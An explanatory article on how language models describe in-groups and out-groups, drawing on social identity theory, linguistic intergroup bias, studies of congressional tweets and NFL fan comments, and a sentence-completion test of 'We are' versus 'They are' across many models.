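# How language models frame in-groups and out-groups in politics and sport

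## In-groups, out-groups and what counts as biased framing

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. People use these programs to write match reports, campaign speeches, news summaries and answers to political questions, and much of that text is about competing groups such as parties, nations and teams. Researchers test whether a model describes one side more kindly than the other, and under what conditions. Most of their tests concern politics, usually the two main parties of the United States, and few concern sports teams.

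The terms in-group, out-group and intergroup bias come from social psychology. An in-group is a group the speaker belongs to, and an out-group is one the speaker does not belong to, often a rival. For a language model, the speaker is the voice it adopts. Intergroup bias is a systematic difference in how a speaker treats or describes the two groups. The terms are relative to the speaker, so Liverpool's supporters are an in-group when one of them is talking and an out-group when an Everton supporter is.

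### Social identity and the minimal group experiments

An older theory held that groups become hostile when they compete for something scarce. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif divided boys at holiday camps into opposing groups and set them contests that only one group could win. Friendships between boys who were now in different groups quickly broke up. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) accepted that a clash of interests breeds hostility but argued that groups will compete even without one.

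Their account, social identity theory, starts from self-esteem. A person's social identity is the part of their self-image that derives from the social categories to which they see themselves as belonging. People want to think well of themselves, groups carry good or bad repute, and a group's repute depends on comparison with other groups. A member therefore has something to gain from any comparison that puts the in-group ahead, even when nothing material hangs on it. Tajfel and Turner attached conditions to this. The person must have taken the membership to heart, the situation must allow a comparison on some quality that matters, and the other group must be a relevant one to compare with. (A Dutch football supporter has little to prove against a cricket team.)

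The theory grew out of the minimal group experiments, which Henri Tajfel and his colleagues ran around 1970. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the procedure. Participants aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots appeared on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each of them privately which group they were in, such as "overestimators" or "the Klee group", supposedly because of their answers but in fact at random. Nobody knew who else was in their group. Each participant then divided money between pairs of other participants, knowing only each one's code number and group, and received none of it.

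The participants chose from tables of paired payments, which the experimenters had designed to separate different motives. For example, one option might pay 15 each to a member of the in-group and a member of the out-group, while another pays them 10 and 4. The first option pays both recipients more, so anyone who chooses the second gives up 5 for the in-group to gain a lead of 6 over the out-group. According to Tajfel and Turner, participants reliably favoured their own group, and in doing so cared more about the size of the lead than about the in-group's own total. Fairness also influenced their choices considerably. In a later version, the experimenters said openly that they had assigned the groups at random, and the favouritism remained.

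One objection is that the participants, having heard about nothing except groups, did what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that the participants' reports, written after the sessions, showed no shared idea of how they were supposed to behave. Only a tiny minority had guessed the hypothesis, and they did not always act on it. Tajfel and Turner also argued that the objection, even if correct, would not explain why a bare mention of groups should prompt people to compete when it could as easily prompt them to split the money evenly.

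Researchers have since found the effect in people other than British schoolboys. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) sorted 1,850 people into groups by a colour-identification task and had them choose repeatedly between a selfish and a generous division of points. The odds of a generous choice were about 4.6 times as high when the other player belonged to the in-group. Favouritism appeared in every country, though its size varied widely. The groups were a little more than minimal, because each participant had first competed against a member of the other group for a cash bonus.

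### Favouring one's own side without hating the other

The social psychologist Marilynn Brewer spent much of her career arguing that favouritism towards one's own group is distinct from hostility towards others. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, describes a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, nearly all of which rated themselves above every other group on traits such as honesty and friendliness. But how highly a group rated itself had essentially no correlation with how much social distance it kept from outsiders. Brewer also pointed to minimal group experiments in which favouritism all but vanished when participants had to hand out penalties instead of rewards. That second argument now looks weaker. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that a 2017 review of four decades of minimal group research found only a few studies confirming a gap between rewards and penalties,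 and several that found none.

Love of one's own group and dislike of another do go together when people see the other group as a threat, and Brewer did not claim otherwise. In one study of Black South Africans, stronger identification with the in-group went with more negative attitudes towards Afrikaners but was unrelated to attitudes towards English-speaking whites. Brewer argued that even in a contest only one side can win, such as an election or a football match, attachment to one side does not have to bring hostility towards the other.

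More recent work with real partisans and fans fits this. The Max Planck Institute's *How Parochialism and Altruism Shape Our Conflict Behavior* (2025) describes five studies with more than 1,100 participants, including football fans, supporters of American political parties and members of indigenous communities in Ethiopia. Participants made choices that cost or earned other people real money. Their willingness to disadvantage an out-group varied between out-groups and depended mainly on how intense they felt the conflict with each one to be. Schmidtke and Kuperman (2024) found a similar bias in wording. People chose more positive language for their own group, but there was only weak evidence that they chose more negative language for the other.

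Researchers who study language models score in-group solidarity and out-group hostility separately. In-group solidarity means more positive language about the in-group than about the out-group, and out-group hostility means more negative language about the out-group than about the in-group. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) applied both measures to sentences that models produced after the openings "We are" and "They are". Both measures are comparisons, so "hostility" in this sense can be very mild. If 2% of a model's sentences about "us" and 4% of its sentences about "them" are negative, the model shows out-group hostility, even though 96% of its sentences about "them" are not negative.

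Political scientists use a related term, affective polarization, for how partisans feel about each other, as distinct from how far they disagree on policy. *Affective Polarization in the American Public* (Druckman and Levy, 2021) defines it as the gap between people's positive feelings towards their own party and their negative feelings towards the opposing one. *The origins and consequences of affective polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for the animosity between Democrats and Republicans, who call each other hypocritical, selfish and closed-minded and do not want to socialize across party lines. The two definitions can give different results, because the gap also widens when people grow fonder of their own party without growing more hostile to the other.

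### Linguistic intergroup bias

Counting positive and negative words misses a subtler way of taking sides. Suppose two strikers, one ours and one theirs, each give money to a children's hospital, and in the next match each of them pulls a defender's shirt. A loyal supporter might report the four events like this:

| | Our striker | Their striker |
|---|---|---|
| Gives to the hospital | "is generous" (abstract) | "gave some money" (concrete) |
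| Pulls a shirt | "pulled his shirt" (concrete) | "is a cheat" (abstract) |

Every entry could pass as true, but a listener will infer different things from each. "Is generous" describes a lasting trait and leads the listener to expect more of the same, whereas "gave some money" describes a single act. The supporter describes our striker's good deed and their striker's foul as signs of character, and the other two events as isolated incidents.

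The psychologist Anne Maass named this pattern linguistic intergroup bias. People tend to describe good in-group acts and bad out-group acts in more abstract terms than bad in-group acts and good out-group acts. Maass (1989), in *Language use in intergroup contexts*, reported three experiments. In one, participants chose from a fixed set of descriptions, ranging from verbs for a single visible act to more abstract adjectives. In another, they wrote their own descriptions. Both experiments found the predicted pattern, and the third showed that the choice between abstract and concrete wording helps to maintain stereotypes.

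It is less clear why people do this. One possible reason is loyalty to their group. Another is expectation, since people may describe what they expected in abstract terms and what surprised them in concrete ones, and they expect good things of their own side. Maass (1995), in *Linguistic intergroup bias*, tested the expectation explanation with northern and southern Italians. Participants described behaviour that matched the regional stereotype more abstractly whether it was good or bad, which fits the expectation explanation but not the loyalty one. Loyalty seems to contribute as well, though. Another article by Maass, also titled *Linguistic intergroup bias*, reports two other experiments in which hunters, environmentalists and Italians from both regions showed a larger bias when the experimenters had first threatened their group's identity.

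The expectation account matters for language models because a program that has learned statistics about who usually does what could reproduce the whole table above without being loyal to any group.

Measuring the abstractness of language can also reveal bias that more obvious tests miss. Maass (1996), in *Implicit Versus Explicit Strategies of Out-Group Discrimination*, compared 88 supporters of two basketball teams, one with a reputation for open hostility and one whose fans frowned on aggression. The aggressive fans discriminated more when they allocated rewards or assigned traits, but the two groups were about equally biased in the abstractness of their language. People can apparently hold back an insult more easily than they can control their choice between a verb and an adjective. Experiments could test whether the same is true of a chatbot trained to avoid insults, but they would need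 to measure more than insults.

Govindarajan, Mahowald and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Probing for the Influence of Affect and Specificity on Intergroup Bias*, adapted the idea for computer analysis of large collections of text. They replaced the abstractness of the verb or adjective with the level of detail in the whole sentence, and the social desirability of the act with the writer's apparent attitude to the person. They also took a broader view of bias than most earlier computational work on language, which had concentrated on slurs and other negative wording. They hold that the relation between speaker and target shapes all language, including friendly language.

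### Speaking as, about and to a member of a group

A language model has no party or club of its own, so researchers who apply these ideas to it have to specify whose in-group they mean. A model can write as a member of a group, about groups, or to a member of a group. If a user tells it to write as a lifelong Celtic supporter, the in-group is Celtic's for as long as the model keeps up that voice. If it writes a match report for a general reader, it has adopted no side and there is strictly no in-group, so a researcher can only check whether it treats Celtic and Rangers the same way. If a user mentions supporting Celtic and asks whether the penalty was fair, the in-group is the user's.

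Testing a model for bias in one role does not show whether it is biased in others. A model that mocks Rangers when a user tells it to write as a Celtic fan is following an instruction, and it may write impartial match reports. A model whose match reports are impartial could still tell each team's supporters, in private conversations, that the referee was unfair to their team, and a test of the reports would not reveal this.

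The kind of model limits which roles a researcher can test. Developers train a base model only to predict the next piece of text, so it continues whatever it receives. If the text begins "We are", the "we" is whoever might plausibly have written it. Developers train an instruction-tuned model, such as one used in a chatbot, by further training a base model to follow requests, and it can take on all three roles.

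In any of the roles, the basic tool is the counterfactual prompt pair, which is two prompts (the texts that a model receives) that differ only in one group cue. A researcher might ask for a paragraph about a Labour councillor who missed a vote, then for the same paragraph about a Conservative one. Once the researcher has allowed for chance variation between runs, any remaining difference in the output must come from the cue.

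Researchers call such a difference bias. In *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) use the word as shorthand for output that a reader could plausibly interpret as favouritism or hostility if a person had written it. In this sense, bias is a pattern in text and does not imply that the program has loyalties, grudges or a sense of belonging. Their abstract departs from this usage by suggesting that models internalize attitudes and worldviews, which scores for sentences cannot establish. They add that not every us-and-them pattern does harm, even among people, as when a small child prefers familiar faces.

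### When unequal description is bias

Even a difference that clearly comes from the group cue is not necessarily a fault, because groups really do differ. An accurate review of the season will describe the champions more favourably than the team that finished last, and an accurate summary of a corruption trial will describe the party whose treasurer went to prison less favourably than its rivals. Researchers therefore need a standard for judging whether a description is biased, and they use several that conflict.

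Descriptions of two groups can be judged by equal treatment, which requires the same output for both or output that is equally warm, long and helpful, or by accuracy, which requires each description to fit the facts, however unequal the result. In *How live Twitter commentaries by professional sports clubs can reveal intergroup dynamics*, Burgers, Beukeboom and colleagues (2023) used two measures that show how much these standards can differ. They studied the match-day tweets of clubs in the top Dutch football division, measuring balance, the share of a club's feed that went to each side's events, and fairness, the share of each side's events that the feed reported at all. If a match ends 4–1 and a feed reports every goal once, four-fifths of its goal tweets concern the winners, so its goal coverage is unbalanced but perfectly fair. The clubs favoured themselves on both measures for good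 events, but Burgers and colleagues found no difference on either measure for bad events.

A model can also be judged by how closely it matches the way people talk. Hu and colleagues compared models both with strict parity and with sentences people had written on the web. Those sentences favoured "we" over "they", so a model could match them exactly and still fail the test of parity. Whether that counts against the model depends on what it is used for. A political scientist simulating partisan voters needs the partisanship, and a simulated fan with no preference between the teams would be unrealistic, but the same favouritism would be a defect in a news summary.

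Careful design can remove some of the disagreement. If two prompts describe the same invented foul, in the same minute and with the same injury, and differ only in the name of the offending player's team, then no fact in them justifies a harsher verdict on one team. Accuracy and equal treatment then require the same verdict for both. The two standards conflict when prompts ask about the real past, because clubs have different histories, and a model that gave two clubs the same history would be wrong about at least one of them.

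## How members of Congress and football fans speak of their own side and the other

Language models learn from text that people have written, so it helps to know how people write about groups before judging how models do. Hu and colleagues' comparison with web sentences about "us" and "them" gives a rough answer, because it counts positive and negative sentences without regard to who wrote them or about whom. The computational linguist Venkata Govindarajan and colleagues looked more closely at tweets in which members of the United States Congress mention each other and at comments that American football fans post during games. The writer's side is easy to establish in both. For both, they also tested how well a language model could tell from the wording who was on whose side.

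### Anger and admiration in Congress

Govindarajan, Atwell and colleagues (2022), in *How people talk about each other*, collected 3,033 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2010 and 2021, each mentioning one other member. They sampled equal numbers of tweets about members of the writer's own party and members of the other party. Party membership is public, so nobody had to judge whether a tweet was in-group or out-group.

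Three paid annotators read each tweet and chose, from a list of eight emotions, those that the writer seemed to express towards the person mentioned. These can differ from the tweet's overall mood. For example, a tweet about a colleague's death is sad but may express mostly admiration for the colleague. The annotators did not know who had written the tweet, and the researchers replaced the other member's name with "@Doe" so that the person's party would not influence them. An emotion counted if at least two annotators chose it.

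| Emotion towards the person mentioned | Same party | Other party |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 32.2% | 21.4% |
| Interest | 27.2% | 18.6% |
| Admiration | 22.2% | 9.1% |
| Anger | 1.0% | 15.1% |
| Disgust | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| Sadness | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| No emotion | 14.5% | 19.1% |

(The percentages are shares of all the labels in a column, not of the tweets, because a tweet can have more than one label. Fear and surprise were too rare to include.)

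Members of Congress directed their public anger and disgust almost entirely at the other party. The two emotions make up 29% of the labels on out-group tweets and about 1% of those on in-group tweets. Joy and admiration are more common in in-group tweets, so the tweets show both out-group hostility and in-group solidarity. But joy is the most common emotion in both groups of tweets, and joy, interest and admiration together account for about half of the out-group labels. Legislators need votes and co-sponsors from the other party, and they thank the people who provide them.

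The Twitter accounts of John Boehner, Paul Ryan and Nancy Pelosi drew 64.3% of the out-group anger and 63.7% of the disgust, although only 11.9% of all the tweets mentioned them. Each was Speaker of the House of Representatives for part of the period. The Speaker leads the majority party in the House and has great influence over what comes to a vote, so an attack on the Speaker is often an attack on everything that party is trying to pass. Members expressed anger at 51 people and disgust at 45, but the 15.1% in the table comes much more from how they treated opposing leaders than from how they treated ordinary colleagues in the other party. A model that had picked up the same pattern would be harsh about a Speaker and civil about an obscure member of Congress, so a test that used only famous names would exaggerate its hostility to the party.

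Govindarajan and colleagues found a similar distribution of emotions among Democrats and Republicans, probably in part because their sample spans two presidencies and periods when each party held power in Congress. Over shorter periods the parties can look quite different, because politicians attack more when they are out of power. *Partisanship on Social Media*, a study of tweets by many American politicians, covers the four years from the 2016 election, when Republicans held the White House. The odds that a tweet about the opposing party was negative were 56% higher for Democrats than for Republicans. After Democrats won back the House in 2018, they became less negative and Republicans became more negative. *Affective Representation in Congress* (2026) proposes that lawmakers match their emotional tone to the mood of their party's voters, which depends heavily on whether the party holds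 the presidency.

The parties may also differ over the longer term. *Democrats are disproportionately driving the rise in angry congressional tweets, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 2.2 million official tweets by members of Congress. Angry language increased over the years, mostly because of Democrats, and the increase began before Donald Trump became president. Annelise Russell, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the gap between the parties was not huge. The similarity that Govindarajan and colleagues report therefore seems a fair summary of whom the parties direct their anger at, but not evidence that they are equally angry in any given year.

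The 3,033 tweets do not show how often politicians praise their own side compared with attacking the other, because the researchers fixed the proportion of in-group and out-group tweets in advance. *Partisanship on Social Media* reports that, of politicians' tweets that discussed either party or its leading figures, 35% were positive about the writer's own party and 29% were negative about the other. Politicians rarely criticized their own party (7%) or praised the other (9%). Ordinary users liked and shared the attacks more than the praise, so a sample of political tweets selected by popularity will be more hostile than what the politicians actually wrote.

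### Guessing the relation from the wording

With both names hidden, it is surprisingly hard to tell whether a tweet concerns a party colleague or an opponent. Two members of Govindarajan's team, a social scientist and a computational linguist, tried it on 50 tweets they had not seen before. The measure of success was the F1 score, which combines two rates. For the out-group label, these are the share of tweets labelled out-group that really are out-group (precision) and the share of real out-group tweets that receive the label (recall):

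F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1, or 100 on the scale used for the models below. The two judges scored 0.67 and 0.63. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about 0.51.

The judges said afterwards that they had relied too heavily on tone, assuming that friendly tweets were about a party colleague and unfriendly ones about an opponent. An unfriendly tone was a reliable sign of an opponent, as the table of emotions shows, but members of Congress often say friendly things about opponents too. One out-group tweet reads "A worthy bipartisan cause - thank you @Doe for your leadership on this issue". The word "bipartisan" indicates that @Doe belongs to the other party, since a politician has little reason to call a cause bipartisan when thanking someone from their own.

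Language models detected more of these signals. BERTweet, a small language model trained on 850 million English tweets, scored 74.1 after Govindarajan and colleagues trained it further on labelled examples from their collection. Training it to identify the emotion as well as the group relation raised the score to 77.3 and made it much better at recognizing disgust. A simple rule based only on a tweet's overall sentiment scored 56.3, so the model must have been using something besides tone. Compared with the judges, it did best on warm tweets about opponents.

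This result does not show that the model understands Congress better than people do. The human judges read only 50 tweets, so chance alone could easily move a score by ten points. The model was scored on a different set of tweets, after training on thousands of answers that the judges never saw. It also made some elementary mistakes, such as labelling a tweet in-group when the writer was plainly disgusted with the person mentioned. Govindarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have relied on accidental features of their collection, and a follow-up study that altered its internal representations of the two groups did not establish what it relied on.

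Hiding the names was essential because a model that knows a politician's party can get the answer right without learning anything from how the politician talks. *C-QUERI* (2025) trained a similar model to predict committee members' parties from their questions in congressional hearings. The text gave only subtle clues without the speakers' names, but accuracy jumped to 92% when the names were left in. A high score on unmasked political text is therefore weak evidence that a model can read group relations.

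### Tagging who a fan is talking about

To look for linguistic intergroup bias, researchers need to know which events are good for the writer's side. In sport, they can tell from the state of the game, without relying on anyone's reading of the text. Tweets from Congress come with no such measure.

In *Do they mean 'us'?*, Govindarajan, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied fans of the National Football League (NFL), the main professional league in American football. Each of its 32 teams has a forum on the discussion site Reddit, where moderators open a thread for every game, so the two teams' fans comment on the same plays at the same time in separate threads. The researchers collected over 6 million comments from 1,104 threads, covering 569 games in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons. They assumed that everyone who posted in a team's forum supported that team, which must be true of most commenters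 but not all.

They then matched each comment to the win probability at the time of posting. Win probability is a statistical estimate of a team's chance of winning, based on factors such as the score, the time left, the position of the ball and the betting odds. If the Jets have a 71% win probability against the Bears, the game is going well for Jets fans, regardless of what they write about it.

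The next step was to mark every reference to a team, its players or its fans. The tag [IN] stands for the team that the commenter supports, [OUT] for the opponent in that game, and [OTHER] for any other NFL team. One fan wrote that "if the ravens and chiefs beat these dudes by double digits", then so should "we". An annotator would deal with it like this:

1. "The ravens" and "chiefs" are both NFL teams, but neither is playing in this game, so each gets [OTHER].
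2. "These dudes" have already lost heavily to both of those teams, and the fan now wants to beat them as well. They are today's opponents and get [OUT].
3. "We" is the fan's own team and gets [IN].

The tagged comment begins "if [OTHER] and [OTHER] beat [OUT]" and ends "so should [IN]". Once thousands of comments are in this form, a computer can count who fans mention and what words they use for them.

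Many comments are harder to tag. The commenter who wrote "What a conservative play call" named nobody, but their team had a 9% chance of winning at the time, and fans of a losing team tend to complain about their own coach, so the annotator tagged the whole sentence as an implicit reference to the in-group. Other comments require knowledge of the sport. A remark about the bathrooms at Lambeau is a dig at the Green Bay Packers, but readers will only recognize it if they know that Lambeau Field is the team's stadium.

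Govindarajan tagged 1,499 comments himself to serve as the expert standard. Of these, 26.7% contained no reference to any team. In the rest, 76.3% of references were to the in-group and 14.6% to the opponent. Fans in these threads write mostly about their own team, and they often complain about it. A model that simulates a fan who spends the whole game insulting the other team may therefore make that fan more hostile than real fans are, at least among themselves.

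Three undergraduates tagged 318 of the same comments and were allowed to look up players and match reports. Their average agreement with the expert, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.65. Some disagreements had no clear right answer. For example, when a fan wrote "Can't do that against an offense this good", some annotators thought "an offense" meant the opponents, and others took the comment as a general remark about football.

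### How GPT-4o and Llama-3 did at the tagging

The researchers gave the same 318 comments to two models. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o written instructions and worked examples, and they further trained Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, on the remaining 1,181 expert-tagged comments. They tried each model without the win probability, with it as a percentage, and with it as a phrase such as "very likely to lose". In some runs they also varied how random the model's word choices were, making them most random when the game was closest.

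GPT-4o's best overall score was 69.0 and Llama-3's was 71.0, compared with 30.8 for random tagging. Both models scored a little above the undergraduates' 65, but Govindarajan and colleagues caution against reading this as better understanding. The answers counted as correct were one person's judgements, and Llama-3 had trained on more than a thousand of them. Llama-3 was better at finding references to the in-group, while GPT-4o was better at finding references to opponents, probably because it recognized more names and nicknames.

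GPT-4o handled percentages poorly. Its explanations described win probabilities as "low" whether they were 1% or 41%, and rarely reflected the fact that if one team has a 20% chance, the other must have about 80%. Using phrases instead seemed to help slightly. With the varied randomness, GPT-4o's overall score rose from 68.3 with percentages to 69.0 with phrases, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Without the varied randomness, the score was 66.8 in both formats. Adding the win probability made no noticeable difference to Llama-3's results. Most comments are clear without the win probability, since "our defense" refers to the same team whatever the score.

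These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Both models date from 2024 and have been replaced by far stronger ones, and there seem to be no published results for newer models on the same comments. GPT-4o's difficulty with percentages does not show that other models have the same difficulty.

Two later papers studied related skills. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) used a language model to identify whom political comments attacked, distinguishing leaders from their supporters and from broader groups. On 626 comments, the model's agreement with human answers was 0.724 on the Jaccard index, where 1 is perfect agreement. The index divides the number of targets that both named by the number that either named. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) examined a model's internal activity as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and found a single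 direction that separated Republican from Democratic text well. Neither skill is quite the same as recognizing a group relation, because a model can recognize an insult to a senator, or the style of a Republican, without identifying whether the writer and the target are on the same side.

### What changes when a team is winning

The 1,499 comments tagged by hand were too few to establish trends, so the researchers used Llama-3 to tag 100,000 more. They used a version that was not given the win probability. Including it could have influenced the tags and so created the trends they were looking for. They also checked that the model's accuracy did not vary with win probability.

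They sorted the comments into 20 windows, each covering 5 percentage points of win probability. They then calculated how often each kind of reference occurred in each window and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope shows how the frequency changes as the commenter's team becomes more likely to win. R-squared is the share of the variation between windows that the line accounts for.

| Kind of reference | Slope (×10⁻⁴) | R-squared |
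|---|---|---|
| Any team | −19.3 | 0.72 |
| No team | 2.4 | 0.65 |
| In-group | −2.8 | 0.31 |
| "We" for the in-group | −2.0 | 0.61 |
| "They" for the in-group | −0.3 | 0.15 |
| Out-group | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| "They" for the out-group | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Fans refer to teams less often as their own team becomes more likely to win, and more of their comments mention no team. Govindarajan and colleagues describe fans of a winning team as moving away from particular players and events towards short expressions of excitement. They interpret this as a subtle form of intergroup bias, comparable to the choice between saying someone "is generous" and saying they "gave some money". Comment length could also explain part of the change, because a short cheer has less room for names than a long complaint. References would then become rarer even if fans' attitudes to the team stayed the same.

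Most of the trends are also small. If the slopes are per percentage point of win probability, as their size suggests, then −2.0 × 10⁻⁴ means that the frequency of "we" drops by about two percentage points between a team that is certain to lose and one that is certain to win. The R-squared values make the trends seem stronger because each line is fitted to 20 averages, and averaging thousands of comments removes most of the noise. They do not show that win probability predicts much about a single comment. The researchers call the decline in in-group references remarkably linear, but an R-squared of 0.31 is too low to support that description.

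References to the opponent, the out-group, stay about level as a share of all comments, whatever the score. The slope of 2.5 in the table comes from counting only comments that refer to a team, so it doesn't show that fans talk more about the opponent when they are winning. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 comments mention a team when things are going badly and 650 do when things are going well, and that 140 mention the opponent in both cases. The opponent's share of comments that mention a team then rises from 20% to about 21.5%.

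### "We" in defeat

Football fans use "we" more when their team is less likely to win, although Govindarajan and colleagues report this finding inconsistently. They write that fans use "we", the most inclusive term for their team, more at higher win probabilities. In the next sentence they write that fans use it more at lower ones, and there they call it a singular pronoun. The negative slope supports the second statement. They seem to have based the first on "we" declining less steeply than in-group references as a whole, but that comparison means little without knowing how common each was to begin with. Govindarajan confirmed the second statement in an interview with Bohn (2025), in *The Language of Fandom*. He had expected more "we" and "us" when a team was doing well, but found more when it was doing badly, which he likened to rallying the troops.

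His expectation was reasonable, given a famous earlier result. In *Basking in Reflected Glory*, Cialdini, Borden and colleagues (1976) had experimenters telephone students at a university with a strong football team and ask how a particular game had gone. Among students describing a win, 32% said something like "we won", compared with 18% who used "we" when describing a loss. At a second university, the figures were 26% for a win and 13.5% for a game the team did not win. Cialdini and colleagues argued that people advertise their connection with winners to look good. In support, they found that the difference was large among students who had just heard from the caller that they had done badly in a quiz (40% against 14%) and almost absent among those who heard they had done well (24% against 22%).

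Later experiments on pronouns have had less clear results. Jensen, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Forty years of BIRGing*, repeated two of the 1976 studies. They confirmed that students wear more university clothing after a win. They did not reproduce the results of the telephone study, but did report greater use of first-person plural pronouns. Braun, Goudbeek and Krahmer (2019), in *Language and Emotion*, had people play table football and then choose between ready-made sentences for a match report. Winners and losers were equally likely to choose "we", but they differed in whom they preferred to talk about, with losers choosing sentences that praised their opponents over sentences that criticized themselves.

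Reddit fans may behave differently from the students in 1976 because their audience is different. Cialdini and colleagues argued that a connection with a winning team brings most prestige when the listener does not share it. They tested this by having some callers claim to be from the university and others from out of town. The results were in the predicted direction but fell just short of statistical significance. In a team's own forum everybody shares the connection, so a fan has little to gain by advertising it or to lose by admitting it after a bad quarter. The students were also describing a finished game, whereas a fan in a live thread can still discuss what the team ought to do next. Govindarajan and colleagues quote several such comments from the losing side, including "We need a rebuild of the players and coaching staff".

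As that comment shows, "we" marks a writer's side without implying anything kind about it. A researcher who scored only the sentiment of fans' sentences about "us" might mistake a run of such complaints for disloyalty, even though the commenters had stayed to the end of a lost game to write them. Sentiment does follow the result. *The triumphs and tragedies of fandom* (Kollrack, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) measured the happiness of the words in tweets about NFL games from 2011 to 2014. Tweets about both teams began cheerfully and became gloomier at kickoff. After half-time the mood recovered for the winning team and stayed low for the losing one. But the study sorted tweets by the team in the hashtag and counted a tweet about the match-up towards both teams, so its curves mix supporters with rivals and neutral viewers and cannot separate a fan's despair at "us" from a rival's contempt for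 "them".

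## Sentence completions that begin "We are" and "They are"

Football fans and members of Congress already have a side when they write, but a language model's side has to come from its prompt, and the shortest cue is a pronoun. Hu and colleagues designed a test that prompts models with "We are" and "They are". Because these prompts name no particular party, nation or team, the test works on almost any model, but it is often hard to tell whom the completed sentences are about.

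### How the test works

The researchers tested 77 models, from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to GPT-4. The procedure for each model had four steps:

1. The model completed each opening repeatedly, writing at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time.
2. The researchers discarded very short sentences and any that shared a run of five words with another sentence. They carried on until they had 1,000 sentences with each opening, which usually meant throwing away 40% to 70% of the output.
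3. A separate program labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. This was a version of RoBERTa, a small language model, that its developers had trained on tweets and then on the task of recognizing sentiment.
4. The researchers fitted two logistic regressions to the 2,000 labelled sentences, one to predict which were positive and one to predict which were negative.

A logistic regression estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome depends on other quantities. Written out in full, the first one is:

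log[p / (1 − p)] = α + β₁ × Ingroup + β₂ × TTR + β₃ × Length

Here p is the probability that a sentence is positive, and Ingroup is 1 for a "We are" sentence and 0 for a "They are" sentence. TTR is the type-to-token ratio, the number of different words in the sentence divided by the total number of words. Length is the number of tokens, rescaled. These last two are there because a repetitive or rambling sentence may be a sign of poor output, and the researchers did not want differences in quality to pass for differences in attitude. The second regression has the same form:

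log[q / (1 − q)] = α + β₁ × Outgroup + β₂ × TTR + β₃ × Length

In the second regression, q is the probability that a sentence is negative, and Outgroup is 1 for sentences that begin "They are". Each regression has its own α and β values. Raising e to the power β₁ gives an odds ratio, which is the model's score for in-group solidarity in the first regression and for out-group hostility in the second.

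Many chatbots do not continue a sentence when given only its opening. GPT-4, for example, would typically respond to "We are" by asking for the rest of the message. When Hu and colleagues explicitly asked chat models to finish the sentence, they got near-duplicates such as "We are ready to tackle any challenge that comes our way." They therefore gave the bare opening, which they call the default prompt, to 56 models, mostly base models. For 28 instruction-tuned models, they put a random sentence from the web before a request for a sentence starting with "We are" or "They are". They tested seven models both ways.

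### Reading the odds ratios

With the default prompt, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher for "We are" than for "They are" (odds ratio 1.93), and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher for "They are" (odds ratio 2.15). All but four of the 56 models showed the first effect, solidarity, and all but six showed the second, hostility, even though Hu and colleagues set a strict threshold for significance (p below 0.0004) to allow for running 112 tests.

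The figure of 1.93 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 30% of a model's "They are" sentences are positive, the odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.93 gives odds of about 0.83 for the "We are" sentences, which is a probability of 0.83 / 1.83, or about 45%. The model therefore writes one and a half times as many positive sentences about "us". The paper describes the result as a sentence being "93% more likely to be positive", which could easily lead a reader to expect 58%.

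The real figures are close to this example. In the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Hu and colleagues give the number of sentences of each kind, from which it is easy to work out percentages:

| Model | Positive: "We" / "They" | Negative: "We" / "They" | Solidarity (odds ratio) | Hostility (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-bison (Google) | 49.3% / 49.9% | 9.4% / 9.8% | 0.96 | 1.03 |
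| GPT-2, smallest version | 48.2% / 27.1% | 13.9% / 27.5% | 2.53 | 2.34 |
| OPT-13B (Meta) | 41.8% / 25.6% | 21.5% / 36.1% | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| LLaMA-13B (Meta) | 65.6% / 43.7% | 2.0% / 14.1% | 2.34 | 7.90 |
| All 56 models | 47.6% / 31.8% | 11.8% / 22.0% | 1.93 | 2.15 |

OPT-13B wrote far more negative sentences about "them" than LLaMA-13B did, and the gap between its negative percentages for "them" and "us" is wider (about 15 points against 12). LLaMA-13B's odds ratio, in the last column, is still about four times as high because the model hardly ever wrote anything negative about "us", and dividing by a very small number gives a large one. Several other models that the paper singles out for extreme hostility have the same profile. Across all 56 models, sentences about "them" were more often positive than negative.

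The human comparison comes from four large collections of web text that developers use to train language models. Hu and colleagues took the sentences that began "We are" or "They are" and applied the same filter, classifier and regressions. The odds of a positive sentence were 68% higher for "We are" (solidarity), and the odds of a negative one were 70% higher for "They are" (hostility). Across the four collections, the odds ratio ranged from 1.36 to 1.97 for solidarity and from 1.43 to 2.21 for hostility, so a different choice of web pages would have produced a different human baseline.

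When Hu and colleagues pooled all the sentences, which makes small differences easier to detect, the solidarity and hostility gaps were both reliably larger in the models' text than in the human text. The human odds ratios were about 13% lower for solidarity and 21% lower for hostility. On average, then, the models somewhat exaggerated the bias in web text. The paper describes 44 models as statistically the same as the human average on solidarity, and 42 on hostility. That wording is too strong, because a test on 2,000 sentences can miss a real difference.

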